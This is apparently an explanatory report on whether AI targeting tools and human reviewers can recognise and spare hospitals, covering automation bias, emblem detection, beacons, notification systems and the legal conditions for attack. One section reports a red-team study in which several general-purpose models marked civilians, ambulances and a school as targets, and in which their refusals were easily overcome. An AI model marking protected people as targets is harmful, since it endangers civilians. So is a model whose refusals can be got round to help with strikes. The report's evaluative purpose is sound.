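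Albergotti compares military AI with self-driving cars, which have some horrific accidents but, he argues, fewer fatal ones than human drivers. The same could turn out to be true of targeting. Crash and mileage counts make the comparison possible for cars, but for targeting it would require a record of which strikes used AI and whom each one killed, and the Pentagon does not publish one.

### Why a person may not catch the mistake

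Witnesses told Congress in September that having a person approve every strike may not be enough to ensure control, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Such approval is the usual assurance given about systems like Maven.

Part of the problem is the time available to review each target. One person working without a break on 1,000 targets in a day would have 86 seconds for each. A team of 50, each working 12 hours, would have 36 minutes per target if they did nothing else. The Pentagon has not said how many people reviewed targets in Iran or for how long, so the actual time per target is unknown and could fall outside this range. Staff cuts and a long-standing shortage of specialists will have reduced it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that even in 2017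 he could barely find people for targeting jobs.

Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that in Gaza they had often spent about 20 seconds reviewing each person whom a program called Lavender marked as a suspected militant, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that its analysts examine each target independently. If the officers are right, their check could catch cases where Lavender had marked a woman, but almost no other mistakes.

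People also tend to defer to a machine when they have time to question it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave students a simulated flying task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out a problem, these students noticed it 59 per cent of the time, while students without an aid noticed the same problems 97 per cent of the time. Many also followed the aid's advice when it was wrong, even though gauges they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

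Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from a human analyst or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly reluctant to trust it. Overreliance appeared among those who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew most. This suggests that a short introductory course might make a reviewer more likely to over-rely on AI. Neither experiment used professional targeting staff, who may be more careful than students and members of the public but are also more tired and have commanders waiting for an answer.

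If the early accounts of Minab are right, officers accepted a label from the Defense Intelligence Agency because it was the official label, a kind of deference that does not require AI. Albergotti reports that human reviewers would normally look at a target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Without older pictures to compare with the new ones, he writes, they would have had little reason to doubt the label. A separate procedure, target vetting, checks the intelligence behind a target. It is optional, and The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone used it for Minab. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

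More time would therefore help only if reviewers used it to look at something other than the record. They could, for example, study a recent image and say what the building appears to be before seeing its label. Someone who saw children in the yard at Minab would probably have identified it as a school. At ten minutes each, checking 13,000 targets would take about 2,200 hours, which five analysts on 12-hour shifts could complete in 38 days. The first day's 1,000 targets would need 14 analysts, or fewer if they started before the war. Ten minutes is a guess, and a hospital that has moved into a converted school could take much longer to recognise. But the pace of the war does little to excuse skipping this check for fixed sites on a list that the military has kept for decades.

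Lack of time is a better excuse for limited checks when a target is moving or newly discovered, because nobody can check it in advance. Software that finds more of these targets each hour leaves less time to review each one, unless the number of reviewers grows too.

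## Can a machine recognise a hospital?

A reviewer who had looked at a recent picture of the Minab school before reading its label would probably have recognised it. Whether software could do the same for a hospital depends on which of three tasks it has to do. Detecting a protective emblem is the easiest, because the red cross is a simple, standard shape designed to stand out. Inferring from images that a building is a hospital is harder, because hospitals have no standard shape and many look like offices or flats. Judging what people are doing inside is harder still, because the evidence is mostly out of sight and the same activity can be innocent or hostile.

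### Finding a red cross

Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021), in *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit*, applied an open-source object detector called Faster R-CNN to video of a mobile military hospital. The detector drew boxes around tents and trucks and, inside some of them, smaller boxes around red crosses. A simple rule can then classify a tent as marked if its box contains the box for a cross.

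A detector of this kind works in four steps:

1. A neural network passes the image through layers of filters. Early layers respond to edges and colours, and later ones to combinations, such as a red cross on a white ground.
2. A smaller network slides over the result and scores boxes of various sizes and shapes for how likely they are to contain any object at all.
3. For the most promising boxes, the detector estimates the probability of each class it has learned ("red cross", "tent", "truck") and adjusts the edges of the box.
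4. It removes duplicate boxes and discards any that score below a threshold.

The developers choose the threshold, and lowering it helps the network detect faint or distant crosses but also causes more false alarms over red and white shop signs. The network learns to recognise crosses from images that people have labelled, so it tends to do badly on crosses that look different from those examples.

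The demonstration shows that a standard tool can find clear markings on tents and trucks. Devitt and colleagues offer it as an illustration and give no miss or false-alarm rates, so it does not show how performance changes with distance, angle, smoke, darkness, damage or partial cover.

In an image 1,920 pixels wide from a high-definition camera with a 40-degree field of view, a cross two metres wide spans about 50 pixels at 100 metres, which is plenty for a detector. At one kilometre it spans about five pixels and would be little more than a reddish smudge. Zooming in to a two-degree view increases this to about 110 pixels, but the camera then covers a strip only 35 metres wide, so somebody has to decide where to point it.

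*A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2023) puts the range for recognising predefined signs at roughly 100 metres. This is a general estimate, and a good lens could make the range much longer. If it is about right for a small attack drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour, the drone would have less than four seconds between recognising the sign and hitting it. Software could break off the attack in that time, but there would be too little time to usefully consult a human operator.

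The viewing angle also affects how visible an emblem is. From ten degrees above the horizon, a five-metre cross painted flat on a roof appears less than a metre tall, about a sixth of its true length. A flag on a wall can't be seen from directly overhead.

At night, the type of sensor is often the problem. A thermal camera measures heat, so red and white paint at the same temperature may look alike. Devitt and colleagues warn that a coloured marking won't necessarily stand out to a pilot using infrared, and that dust and cloud can hide it from any camera. Hinck and colleagues propose training a detector on equal amounts of day and night footage from ordinary and infrared cameras, but they don't report testing one.

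Faster R-CNN is about a decade old, and newer detectors are better. Developers can also add blur, smoke and missing pieces to the training images, which usually makes a detector more robust. But no detector can recover a detail that the sensor never recorded. Signs that emit a signal might avoid some of these limits.

Many hospitals display no emblem, so even a perfect emblem detector would not have protected them. Devitt and colleagues include Kunduz among the attacked hospitals that showed a red crescent, but CENTCOM found no recognised emblem there that the crew could readily see. Their stronger example is Yemen, where the Saudi-led coalition repeatedly hit hospitals that displayed the red crescent and had reported their locations, in the mistaken belief that they were military targets. Devitt and colleagues think automatic detection could have saved lives there, and it might have, if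 the markings were visible to the aircraft's sensors.

### Telling a hospital from an office block

To recognise an unmarked hospital, software has to work from the building itself. Christie, Fendley and colleagues (2017) built the standard public dataset for this task in *Functional Map of the World*. It contains over a million satellite images from more than 200 countries, sorted into 62 categories of building and land use, including hospitals. They warn that identifying a building's purpose from a single overhead image can be "difficult, if not impossible", because most structures are designed to be recognised from the ground.

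They trained several models and scored each category by its F1. F1 is 2PR/(P+R), where P is precision (the share of buildings labelled "hospital" that really are hospitals) and R is recall (the share of real hospitals that get the label). It is high only when both are high. The table gives the range for the four models that used images.

| Category | F1 |
|---|---|
| Wind farm | 0.94–0.97 |
| Helipad | 0.81–0.86 |
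| Average of all categories | about 0.68–0.74 |
| Military facility | 0.51–0.66 |
| Educational institution | 0.48–0.56 |
| Hospital | 0.39–0.46 |
| Police station | 0.20–0.33 |
| Office building | 0.20–0.23 |

Places with a distinctive shape score well, while ordinary-looking buildings defined by their use score badly. Recall measures the share of hospitals found, but F1 alone doesn't show how many were missed. An F1 score of 0.46 could mean that the system found every hospital but raised many false alarms, or that it raised no false alarms but found only 30 per cent of the hospitals.

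The test was also easier than a real search. Christie and colleagues drew a box around each building, so the models never had to find it. They took candidate locations from map data and kept only those whose category people confirmed from the satellite image, which probably removed many hospitals without distinctive features. For most places the models had several images taken at different times. Using them raised one model's hospital score from 0.35 on single images to 0.45.

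These results are nine years old, and the early general-purpose models did worse. *Good at captioning, bad at counting* (2024) tested GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could interpret images, on 35 hospital images from the same dataset. The model had a recall of 0.03 and a precision of 0.25, which means it labelled four images as hospitals and was right about one. It often mistook other categories for blocks of flats.

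Models are much better now, but a current figure for hospitals is hard to find because recent work tends to use other categories. *OmniEarth* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, still takes some images from Functional Map of the World, but gives airports and harbours as examples of the scenes to classify. *GBA-UBF* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2025) labels nearly four million buildings in southern China, but puts health care in the same class as government offices, transport and tourist attractions.

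Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a program recognises hospitals. *Identifying every building's function in large-scale urban areas with multi-modality remote-sensing data* (2024) reports 82 per cent overall accuracy for Shanghai. If one building in a thousand were a hospital, missing every hospital would lower that figure by only 0.1 percentage points. Performance can also vary widely between types of building. *Predicting building types and functions at transnational scale* (2024) reports F1 scores of 0.81 to 0.89 for types of housing but only 0.38 to 0.72 for non-residential functions.

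Models typically confuse plain buildings with one another. In *Satellite Image Classification with Deep Learning* (2020), a model identified only 24 per cent of office buildings correctly, confusing them with fire stations, places of worship, car dealerships, schools and even barns. It identified 37 per cent of police stations correctly. The model in the transnational study classified a large store as an industrial building. Accuracy scores count all such mistakes equally, but a hospital labelled as an office still looks civilian, whereas one labelled as a factory or a military facility may look like a target.

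### Basements, tents and converted schools

These datasets leave out the improvised hospitals that people set up during war. If doctors move into a school, a model can correctly classify the building as a school and still fail to detect that it is being used as a hospital. If they move underground, an image may show only a car park or a ruin on the surface. An unmarked hospital tent looks like any other tent of the same size.

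A classifier that must choose one label for a half-collapsed hospital may reasonably choose "debris or rubble", which is a separate category in Functional Map of the World. A commander could then assume that nobody is there. Developers could let the software give several labels or answer "unknown", but they would also need many images of hospitals that are damaged but still working, and few people can collect and label those.

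A hospital's activity remains visible. Ambulances arrive after each bombardment, people carry stretchers to a door, and a generator runs all night. Software can check hours of video for such signs more consistently than a person can. This takes time, which is available before a planned strike but may not be when the target is fleeting. The signs are also ambiguous. An underground entrance with a generator, guards and vehicles arriving after dark could lead to a hospital or to a headquarters, and a system trained mostly to find headquarters will probably classify it as one. Watching for longer may not resolve the doubt, as at Nasser.

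### What maps and records add

Other sources can supply information that the image lacks. Chen and colleagues write that classification from satellite imagery alone soon hits an "information ceiling", and that place records, such as entries in an online map, contain meaning largely absent from images. Their method starts with the records inside or near each building's outline, giving nearer ones more weight. It next adjusts each building's label towards those of its neighbours, then corrects labels around important landmarks.

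This method suits city planners, but parts of it would be dangerous in a targeting system. It labels each building only by its dominant function, so a block of flats with a clinic on the ground floor counts as housing. Its adjustment towards neighbouring buildings could relabel a small clinic in a street of shops as a shop. A system meant to protect hospitals should keep any sign of medical use, even if it applies to only a small part of the building.

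Maps are also incomplete. Christie and colleagues did not take their labels straight from OpenStreetMap, the volunteer-made world map, because its entries were inconsistent, wrong or missing for a large percentage of buildings. *AgenticCity-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that reason about cities, uses OpenStreetMap for building functions, including health care, but puts unlabelled buildings in a separate class rather than assigning them a function. Targeting software also needs to treat unlabelled buildings as a separate class, since a building without a label may still be a hospital.

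Imagery, public maps and no-strike lists tend to miss the same hospitals. A clinic that opened in a school last week, for example, looks like a school and is on no map or list. If each source missed 30 per cent of hospitals and their failures were independent, all three would miss the same hospital less than 3 per cent of the time. Because their failures are related, the true figure would be higher. A system that accepts a warning from any of the three sources also collects the false alarms of all three.

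Disagreement between sources is useful even when nobody knows which one is right. If a military record describes a barracks and the latest image shows a playground, the software only has to detect the conflict and suspend any attack until a person investigates, without identifying the site as a school. That is much easier than recognising every hospital, but it fails when every source either lacks relevant information or repeats the same old mistake.

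### What is happening inside

Even if software recognised every hospital, that would not show whether anyone was misusing one. Software can detect some outward acts. In trials that Devitt and colleagues describe, a detector picked out a person with a white flag, a person with hands behind the head, and two people with raised hands, away from a rifle on the ground. They suggest that software could follow the sequence from holding a gun to dropping it and raising the hands. But people who surrender mean to be seen. A camera outside a hospital cannot show ammunition that someone has hidden in a storeroom.

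Even visible activity may be ambiguous. Fighters walking into a hospital could be visitors, patients or reinforcements, and the law treats each differently. Software might detect 12 armed men entering and three leaving, but without information about what happened to the other nine, it could not establish that the hospital was sheltering able-bodied fighters.

Training data is also an obstacle. A detector learns to recognise a red cross from thousands of images in which people have correctly marked the cross. To learn to recognise a misused hospital, it would need many examples of hospitals where people had established whether misuse occurred. That is rarely known, as the dispute over Al-Shifa showed. Developers could train the software on analysts' past judgements instead, but it would then learn the analysts' mistakes. Devitt and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents of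 civilian casualties, which attributed the vast majority to human error. A common error was to read hostile intent into observed behaviour.

Devitt and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of system. The first is a minimal system that only recognises what it must not attack, such as marked hospitals and people surrendering. The second would also decide when lethal force is justified. This requires an understanding of people that they consider a remote prospect for machines. AI has advanced a great deal since they wrote, and better reasoning helps a system weigh evidence, but there is often no evidence about what is inside a closed room.

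### Fourteen models and a simulated battlefield

The most direct recent evidence on general-purpose models comes from *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons*, published on 17 November 2026 by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models. For this study, Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov gave military tasks to 14 models from eight American and Chinese developers.

One set of tests used a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, built as a three-dimensional computer scene with trenches, villages, armoured vehicles, soldiers, civilians, journalists, ambulances and medics. Almost 200 camera views imitated those of observer, bomber and kamikaze drones. According to the Russian technology site SecurityLab (2026), an image model then added terrain, video interference and on-screen displays. The models being tested had to mark every visible military target, and they often marked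 civilians, ambulances, medics and soldiers who were surrendering or wounded.

Wilkins (2026), in *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 each selected at least one target 71 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so 36 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 6 per cent. These figures include lawful targets such as tanks, so they measure how often each model took part in targeting and cannot serve as error rates for ambulances. A low rate does not show that a model can recognise ambulances, because a model that refused every request would score zero.

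In a second exercise, models reported whether a drone's camera showed any people, and each positive report led to a simulated strike. Most models kept reporting after seeing images of the casualties. This too is stronger evidence of the models' willingness to assist in strikes than of their ability to recognise what a camera shows.

The third test used real satellite images of Minab from 2024 and 2025, when the school was already fenced off. SecurityLab writes that the more detailed images showed children in a playground. EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 69 per cent of 32 trials. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did not mark it in any of the standard trials. The older Claude Opus 4.6 marked it in 6 per cent of trials, according to SecurityLab.

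The results don't show that newer Claude models are worse at recognising a school, because the older model seldom answered. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, marked a target on the satellite images in only 6 per cent of trials, against 92 per cent for Opus 5.5, according to the Israeli news site NEWSru (2026). The OpenAI models never marked the school in the standard trials, but that may also be because they refused. Vals AI found that refusals were easy to overcome, and the same models then marked the school in 28 to 41 per cent of trials. However, if Opus 5.5's rates for marking any target and for marking the school come from the same trials, about three in four of its answers included the school, which is a bad result for any system that proposes targets.

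Vals AI says its study did not test how accurately the models pick targets, whether their choices would be lawful, or how they would perform in actual American military use. It also did not ask the models to decide on strikes. A tester could separate poor recognition from readiness to comply by first asking each model to identify every building in the image, and only later asking about targets.

The Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal (2026) points out that the tests used commercial models, not the versions that companies supply to armed forces. Vals AI thinks such models are unsuited to guiding live attacks because they are too slow and too demanding for a drone's onboard computer. Its findings are therefore more relevant to decision support, which is what the US military used language models for in Iran. Anthropic, whose models did worst on the school, called the results unacceptable. The company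 has long said that today's most advanced systems are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

### Machines and tired crews

People may not recognise hospitals any better than machines do. The crew at Kunduz looked at a hospital for a long time and mistook it for a Taliban-held compound. In the incidents Devitt and colleagues discuss, people missed signs that civilians were present, or mistook civilians for fighters. In Yemen, most attacks on hospitals came from dynamic targeting, when crews had little time. Software doesn't get tired or frightened, and it can examine every frame of a video. The Decoder cites American officers who say human analysts can examine at most 4 per cent of the intelligence material typically collected.

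However, according to the Pentagon's 2024 figures, human analysts were much better than Maven at recognising objects, especially in bad weather. Those figures are old for this field, and current military models may have closed the gap. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues for assessing such systems under the conditions in which forces use them. Public results of that kind are lacking for hospitals.

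A decision-support system, though, can be well worth having even if it recognises hospitals less reliably than the crew does. Devitt and colleagues describe it as a safety net, which helps whenever it detects a protected site that the crew has missed. Suppose a crew on its own overlooks ten hospitals in every hundred, and a detector finds 40 per cent of hospitals. If the two fail for unrelated reasons, the detector catches four of the ten that the crew overlooks.

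This calculation can fail for two reasons. The hospitals that a crew overlooks are often hard for any sensor to make out, so the detector may catch only one or two of them. The crew may also look less carefully because the detector is there. If the crew's own misses rise from ten to 17, the gain disappears. Misses rose far more steeply than that in the simulated flying task that Skitka and colleagues gave to students.

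The case for machines is therefore best when a crew misses visible evidence, such as a red crescent in the corner of the screen or an ambulance that passes while they are talking on the radio. It is much weaker for a hospital in an unmarked basement at night. An autonomous weapon would have to handle both without a crew, so if its detector found 40 per cent of hospitals, nobody would be there to recognise the other 60 per cent.

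Recognition also depends heavily on what armed forces ask the software to look for. An Israeli colonel quoted in The Decoder describes the benefit as missions that would otherwise never have happened because there were too few staff to assess the intelligence. Armed forces could use the same capacity to search each day's drone footage for ambulances and stretchers near planned targets, but only if a commander assigns it to that work.

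## Could hospitals be marked so that machines can read the sign?

Hospitals would be easier to recognise if they carried a sign that weapons' sensors could read. The red cross dates from 1864, and its design is simple partly so that people can reproduce it quickly in wartime, as D'Cunha and Vignati, two advisers at the ICRC, explain. A person or a colour camera nearby can recognise it in daylight. But many weapons carry infrared or radar sensors instead, and some have no sensor that could detect a sign.

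Armies have had the same trouble protecting their own troops. In the 2003 Iraq war, pilots attacked friendly forces who had put out orange panels, because the panels did not stand out on infrared sensors. Pilots without infrared sensors also attacked friendly troops who carried infrared markers. In *Improving Protection of Humanitarian Organizations in Armed Conflict*, a paper for the US research organisation CNA, Lewis (2022) suggests that aid groups combine both kinds of marking, for example with coloured panels that also reflect infrared. This is probably the easiest improvement to adopt, since it needs no new equipment on the aircraft, but it still depends on a person or program looking at the building before the strike.

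Some weapons do not check for a protective emblem. *A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024) describes cruise missiles that navigate by satellite and a stored map of the terrain. It also describes an artillery shell, the SMArt 155, that searches an area about 150 metres in radius and attacks without an operator's confirmation if a target matches two of three criteria: shape, material and temperature. An armoured ambulance often has the same hull as a troop carrier, so it would probably match even with an emblem painted on its side.

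Better paint would also not help the many civilian hospitals that display no emblem. Under the Fourth Geneva Convention, a civilian hospital may display it only with the state's authorisation. D'Cunha and Vignati write that the responsible authorities decide when, where and how to show it in light of the security situation, so a government that expects its enemy to target hospitals may leave them unmarked. Others mark them late. A photograph in Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* (2026) shows a man painting a cross on a hospital roof in Indian-administered Kashmir in February 2019, as tension between India and Pakistan rose. Aid groups outside the Red Cross movement often use their own logos, as MSF did at Kunduz.

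### An emblem on several frequencies

States accepted in the 1970s that a visual sign was not always enough. Additional Protocol I provides for light and radio signals, including a flashing blue light for medical aircraft at night, and some medical ships and aircraft use such signals today. Hinck and colleagues, who work at the German armed forces' university and staff college, want to give hospitals signs for several kinds of sensor. The table lists these signs, along with the infrared marking that Lewis suggests. Its ranges are rough estimates by Hinck and colleagues.

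| Marking | What could detect it | Range | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painted cross or flag | Colour camera | About 100 metres | Darkness, smoke, partial cover |
| Infrared marking | Infrared camera | About 100 metres | Other sources of heat |
| Radar beacon | Radar receiver on a missile or large drone | 1 to 100 kilometres | Jamming, solid obstacles |
| Radio tag that replies to a signal | Tag reader on the weapon | Metres to a few kilometres | Walls, other radio traffic |
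| Field hospital laid out as a large cross | Radar altimeter of a missile that follows the terrain | Near the target | Few weapons navigate this way |

For a hospital in a fixed building, they propose the following sequence:

1. A beacon at the hospital constantly transmits its position and a secure code.
2. An approaching weapon receives the signal, uses satellite navigation to work out where it is in relation to the hospital, and sends a query to a database.
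3. The database confirms that a protected site is on record at that position and that the code is genuine.
4. The weapon sends a radio signal to a tag at the hospital.
5. The tag replies, and the weapon breaks off the attack and leaves the area.

If one of these links is missing, a human operator could decide.

Hinck and colleagues report no prototype and no trials. Most of the parts exist, since armed forces already track equipment with radio tags and identify friendly aircraft with transponders, but there is no evidence of how often they would all work together. Each extra confirmation makes the sign harder to fake but more likely to fail. If the beacon signal, satellite navigation, the database link and the tag each worked 90 per cent of the time, independently of one another, all four would work together only about 66 per cent of the time. A weapon that needed all four before turning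 away would continue towards about a third of the marked hospitals in its path. A weapon that turned away at the first signal would spare far more of them, but anyone with a transmitter could stop it.

The database also interferes with one of the beacon's best uses, which is marking a hospital that has moved. If staff take the beacon with them to a school, the weapon will find no protected site on record at that address. Digital certificates, which Hinck and colleagues discuss as a way to prevent fakes, might solve this. A trusted authority would sign a small file vouching for the beacon, as is done for websites, and the weapon could check the signature without contacting anyone. The file would take up one or two kilobytes, but a simple radio tag holds only about one, so engineers would have to shrink the file.

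Hinck and colleagues hope that the exchange could begin up to 30 seconds before a missile arrives, which might allow people to leave the building. Nobody can empty an intensive care ward in 30 seconds, so the time is useful only if the weapon can turn away. Every weapon would need a new receiver and software, and states would have to refit or scrap their old ones. Small drones, which account for a growing share of attacks on health care, are the hardest case. Some drop grenades that have no sensors, and an army that buys such drones because they are cheap is unlikely to add a radar receiver.

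### The Red Cross's digital emblem

The Red Cross's "digital emblem" would mark computer systems, such as a hospital's patient records or an aid agency's servers, so that hackers working for a warring party could see that the law protects those systems. ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems* describes it as a signal to "cyber operators". It would not mark buildings, and a missile could not read it. Since a hospital may keep its data in a distant data centre, the emblem would not show where the patients are.

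The project is still years from regular use. The ICRC began studying the idea in 2020 and chose a design called the Authentic Digital Emblem, which uses a cryptographic signature to prove that a system is entitled to protection. Several national Red Cross societies have tested a prototype developed with the Swiss university ETH Zurich. On 9 July 2026 the ICRC opened a second phase of testing and refinement, which Swissinfo expects to take several years. According to La Télé's *CICR : phase d'opérationnalisation d'un emblème humanitaire numérique* (2026), it is still undecided who would certify users.

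Engineers also have to agree on standards. An IETF working group (*Digital Emblems (diem)*) plans to let emblems be looked up through the internet's directory of names and addresses. It had scheduled a final review of its requirements for November 2025, but the document, *Digital Emblems* (Linker, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026), was still a draft in July 2026. Once the standards are agreed, states would have to amend an annex to Protocol I or negotiate a new protocol.

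Two of the ICRC's requirements would also matter for a sign on buildings. D'Cunha and Vignati write that an attacker must be able to check the emblem without anyone noticing, as a soldier can with a painted cross. The German proposal requires the weapon to transmit to the hospital, but few armed forces would make a check that gave away their position. The ICRC also does not want an international body to control who displays the digital emblem. Hinck and colleagues would put a central, neutral authority in charge of theirs, and they suggest the ICRC.

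### Sending coordinates instead

Hospitals and aid groups already have a simpler method, which is to send their locations to the warring parties. This is called humanitarian notification, or deconfliction. OCHA, the UN office that coordinates humanitarian aid, runs such systems in several wars. According to Hamza, in *Syria, Deconfliction of Humanitarian Facilities*, a teaching case built around a UN inquiry, the Syrian system has had seven steps since September 2019:

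1. An organisation fills in a standard form and e-mails it to a central address.
2. OCHA plots the coordinates and sends the map back.
3. The organisation confirms that the map is right.
4. OCHA gives the notification a reference number.
5. OCHA sends it to the US-led coalition, Turkey and Russia, and to the chairs of an international group on Syria, unless the organisation has asked for fewer recipients.
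6. OCHA asks the recipients to acknowledge it.
7. They do so.

An acknowledgement proves only that the message arrived. Someone in each armed force still has to add the site to that force's no-strike list and get the list to the people who fire weapons.

Lewis describes a prototype meant to make aid groups' reports to armed forces more dependable. USAID, then the US government's aid agency, began the project in 2020 with MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and CNA advised on it. At present, formats and procedures differ from one war to the next, reports arrive late or twice, and aid groups often cannot tell whether anyone has read them. The prototype gives aid groups one standard format and lets them choose who receives each report and request a receipt. It stores the reports on a blockchain, a shared record that nobody can alter unnoticed. Lewis suggests using it to track what share of messages each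 armed force acknowledges and how long it takes, and raising any decline at regular meetings.

He also wants every entry on a no-strike list to include a contact at the site. This small change could do a lot of good, because an officer with a phone number can ask about a suspicious camera and deliver the warning the law requires. A tamper-proof record is more useful after a strike, when it would stop an armed force from claiming it had never received the coordinates.

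Armed forces can strike a medical facility even when they have been told where it is. In December 2015 the Saudi-led coalition bombed an MSF mobile clinic in Taiz, Yemen. MSF had shared the coordinates, the clinic had a logo on its roof, and it was on the coalition's no-strike list. When bombs began falling nearby, MSF also phoned its Saudi military contact. According to a count that Lewis quotes, this was at least the coalition's twentieth airstrike on a health facility.

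### Notified hospitals in Syria

The most closely studied failure of notification was in north-west Syria. OCHA set up the system there in 2014, and until the reforms of 2019 it forwarded coordinates without checking them. It expected Russia to pass them on to the Syrian government, so it did not send them there itself, and it did not send them to opposition groups.

After attacks on sites that used the system, UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up a Board of Inquiry to examine seven incidents. The Board left out one, at a hospital in As-Suqylabiyah, because the hospital was neither on the UN's list nor supported by the UN. In a summary published in April 2020, the Board found it "highly probable" that the Syrian government, its allies or both had attacked four sites: a school, a health centre in Rakaya, a surgical hospital in Kafr Nobol and a child protection centre in Ariha. It found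 it "plausible" that they had also attacked a health centre in Kafr Nabutha. It concluded that opposition groups had probably carried out the remaining attack, which killed 11 people in a Palestinian refugee camp. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect reports five "highly probable" attacks by the government side, which overstates the finding on Kafr Nabutha.

OCHA had sent accurate coordinates for Rakaya, Kafr Nabutha and Ariha, but only to Russia. The Board could not establish whether the coordinates reached the Syrian government. It also did not decide whether the pilots or their commanders lacked the coordinates, ignored them, or used them to find the sites. Syria had told the UN in July 2019 that terrorist groups had overrun every health facility in Idlib province. A government that took this position would be unlikely to spare a clinic because it was on a list. At Rakaya,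 the Board found no evidence for Syria's claim and concluded that the centre was treating patients.

The Board made no legal findings. It could not visit any of the sites because Syria did not respond to its requests, UN News (2020) reports. It also did not name Russia, according to *UN refrains from directly blaming Russia for Syria hospital attacks*. Lewis goes further, citing a New York Times investigation when he writes that dozens of Syrian and Russian airstrikes on medical facilities appear to have been deliberate or reckless.

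The Board criticised the notification system because OCHA's guidance gave no standard way to measure coordinates and no procedure to follow after a strike, and recipients did not always have to acknowledge messages. It recommended notifying all parties directly, including the Syrian government, unless an organisation objected for security reasons. The exception matters because staff at a clinic in opposition territory might reasonably fear the government more than they trusted the list.

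### Can a mark make things worse?

That fear applies to any sign that works at a distance. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, told Swissinfo that when states adopted the red cross in 1864, some might have feared that marked ambulances would draw more fire, but "the opposite proved true". His argument is convincing for attackers who want to spare hospitals. For others, the risk depends on how much they would learn from the mark. A large city hospital is on every map, so a beacon reveals almost nothing, but the staff of a clinic in a basement may be relying on secrecy. They can switch off a beacon but cannot take back coordinates they have sent. Radar beacons carry a further danger, because some missiles home in on radar transmitters, and their software would have to distinguish a hospital's signal from an air-defence battery's.

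A false signal would be more tempting than a false painted emblem, because it could stop an attack automatically. Hinck and colleagues point out that even if the weapon only paused to consult an operator, the defenders would gain time to shoot it down. Misuse would also be harder to expose, because nobody can photograph a radio signal. Certificates make forgery difficult, and the issuer can revoke them, but they don't help detect whether fighters are storing rockets in a real hospital with a genuine beacon. Hinck and colleagues also mention revoking every emblem of a side that cheats, but this would be a bad rule because it would remove the sign from hospitals that had done nothing wrong and still had their full legal protection.

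Any beacon can fail if a besieged hospital loses power, a bomb breaks the antenna, or either side jams the signal. Troops jamming enemy drones to protect a town could also unintentionally block the beacon on its hospital. Using several frequencies reduces the risk, but beacons should still supplement painted or reflective panels, which need no electricity, rather than replace them.

The hardest problem is that marking some hospitals can endanger those without a mark, even though their legal protection is unchanged. The emblem makes protection visible "but does not confer protection as such", according to the ICRC commentary that Lewis quotes, and he adds that a hospital's failure to report its location does not reduce an armed force's duties. But when most hospitals are marked, a missing mark becomes evidence that a building is not a hospital. Imagine a district of 1,000 buildings, ten of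 which are hospitals. With no marks, a building chosen at random has a 1 per cent chance of being a hospital. If nine of the ten install beacons, the chance for a building without one falls to about 0.1 per cent. A program that estimates probabilities correctly will therefore rate an attack on an unmarked building as less likely to hit a hospital, which puts the tenth hospital, quite possibly the newest or poorest, in more danger than before. Developers can prevent this by never letting a missing mark reduce the checks that a target must pass. It is harder to stop an analyst who knows that nearly every hospital has a beacon from checking less carefully when there is no signal.

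## Can the rules on losing protection be written as code?

An emblem or a beacon can identify a building as a hospital to a weapon, but it can't show whether the hospital is still protected. That depends on a sequence of conditions in the treaties, which is somewhat like a program and which a programmer could fit on one page.

```
Each condition is TRUE, FALSE or UNKNOWN.

IF hospital is FALSE:
    leave this procedure and apply the ordinary rules on attacks

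IF  harmful_act         is TRUE  (someone is misusing the hospital)
AND warning_received    is TRUE  (the other side got a specific warning)
AND time_was_enough     is TRUE  (any deadline was reasonable and has passed)
AND act_continues       is TRUE  (the misuse is still going on)
AND military_objective  is TRUE  (this part of the building meets the test)
AND harm_not_excessive  is TRUE  (the attack is proportionate)
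AND precautions_taken   is TRUE  (no feasible way to do less harm remains)
THEN the attack may go ahead

OTHERWISE do not attack, and list every condition that is not TRUE
```

A chain of conditions joined by AND is true only if every condition is true. It is false if any condition is false, and unknown if none is false but some are unknown. The program refuses the attack if the chain is false or unknown, but staff can investigate an unknown.

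By contrast, the line that checks whether a building is a hospital has to treat "unknown" as "yes", because a building that may be a hospital must go through the rest of the procedure. This is easy to get wrong. In the programming language Python, an empty field counts as false in a simple test, so a careless line of code would treat every building that nobody had looked up as not a hospital.

The program also contains answers to legal questions that lawyers still dispute. It follows the Red Cross's position that a hospital may not be attacked without a warning, even in self-defence, and it restores protection as soon as the misuse stops. An army with a different view could change those lines of code, but it would still have to choose an answer to each question.

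### Who can fill in the answers

Writing the conditions down is the easy part. The table shows what it would take to give each one a value.

| Condition | What software can check | What it may have no evidence of | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Whether the site is on the no-strike list or a public map | Patients in an unlisted building | How much doubt is enough to treat it as a hospital |
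| Harmful act | Shots, radio signals, armed people in view | Who is inside, and why | Whether the act falls outside the hospital's humanitarian duties |
| Warning received | When and how the warning went out | Whether it reached anyone who could stop the misuse | Whether it was specific enough |
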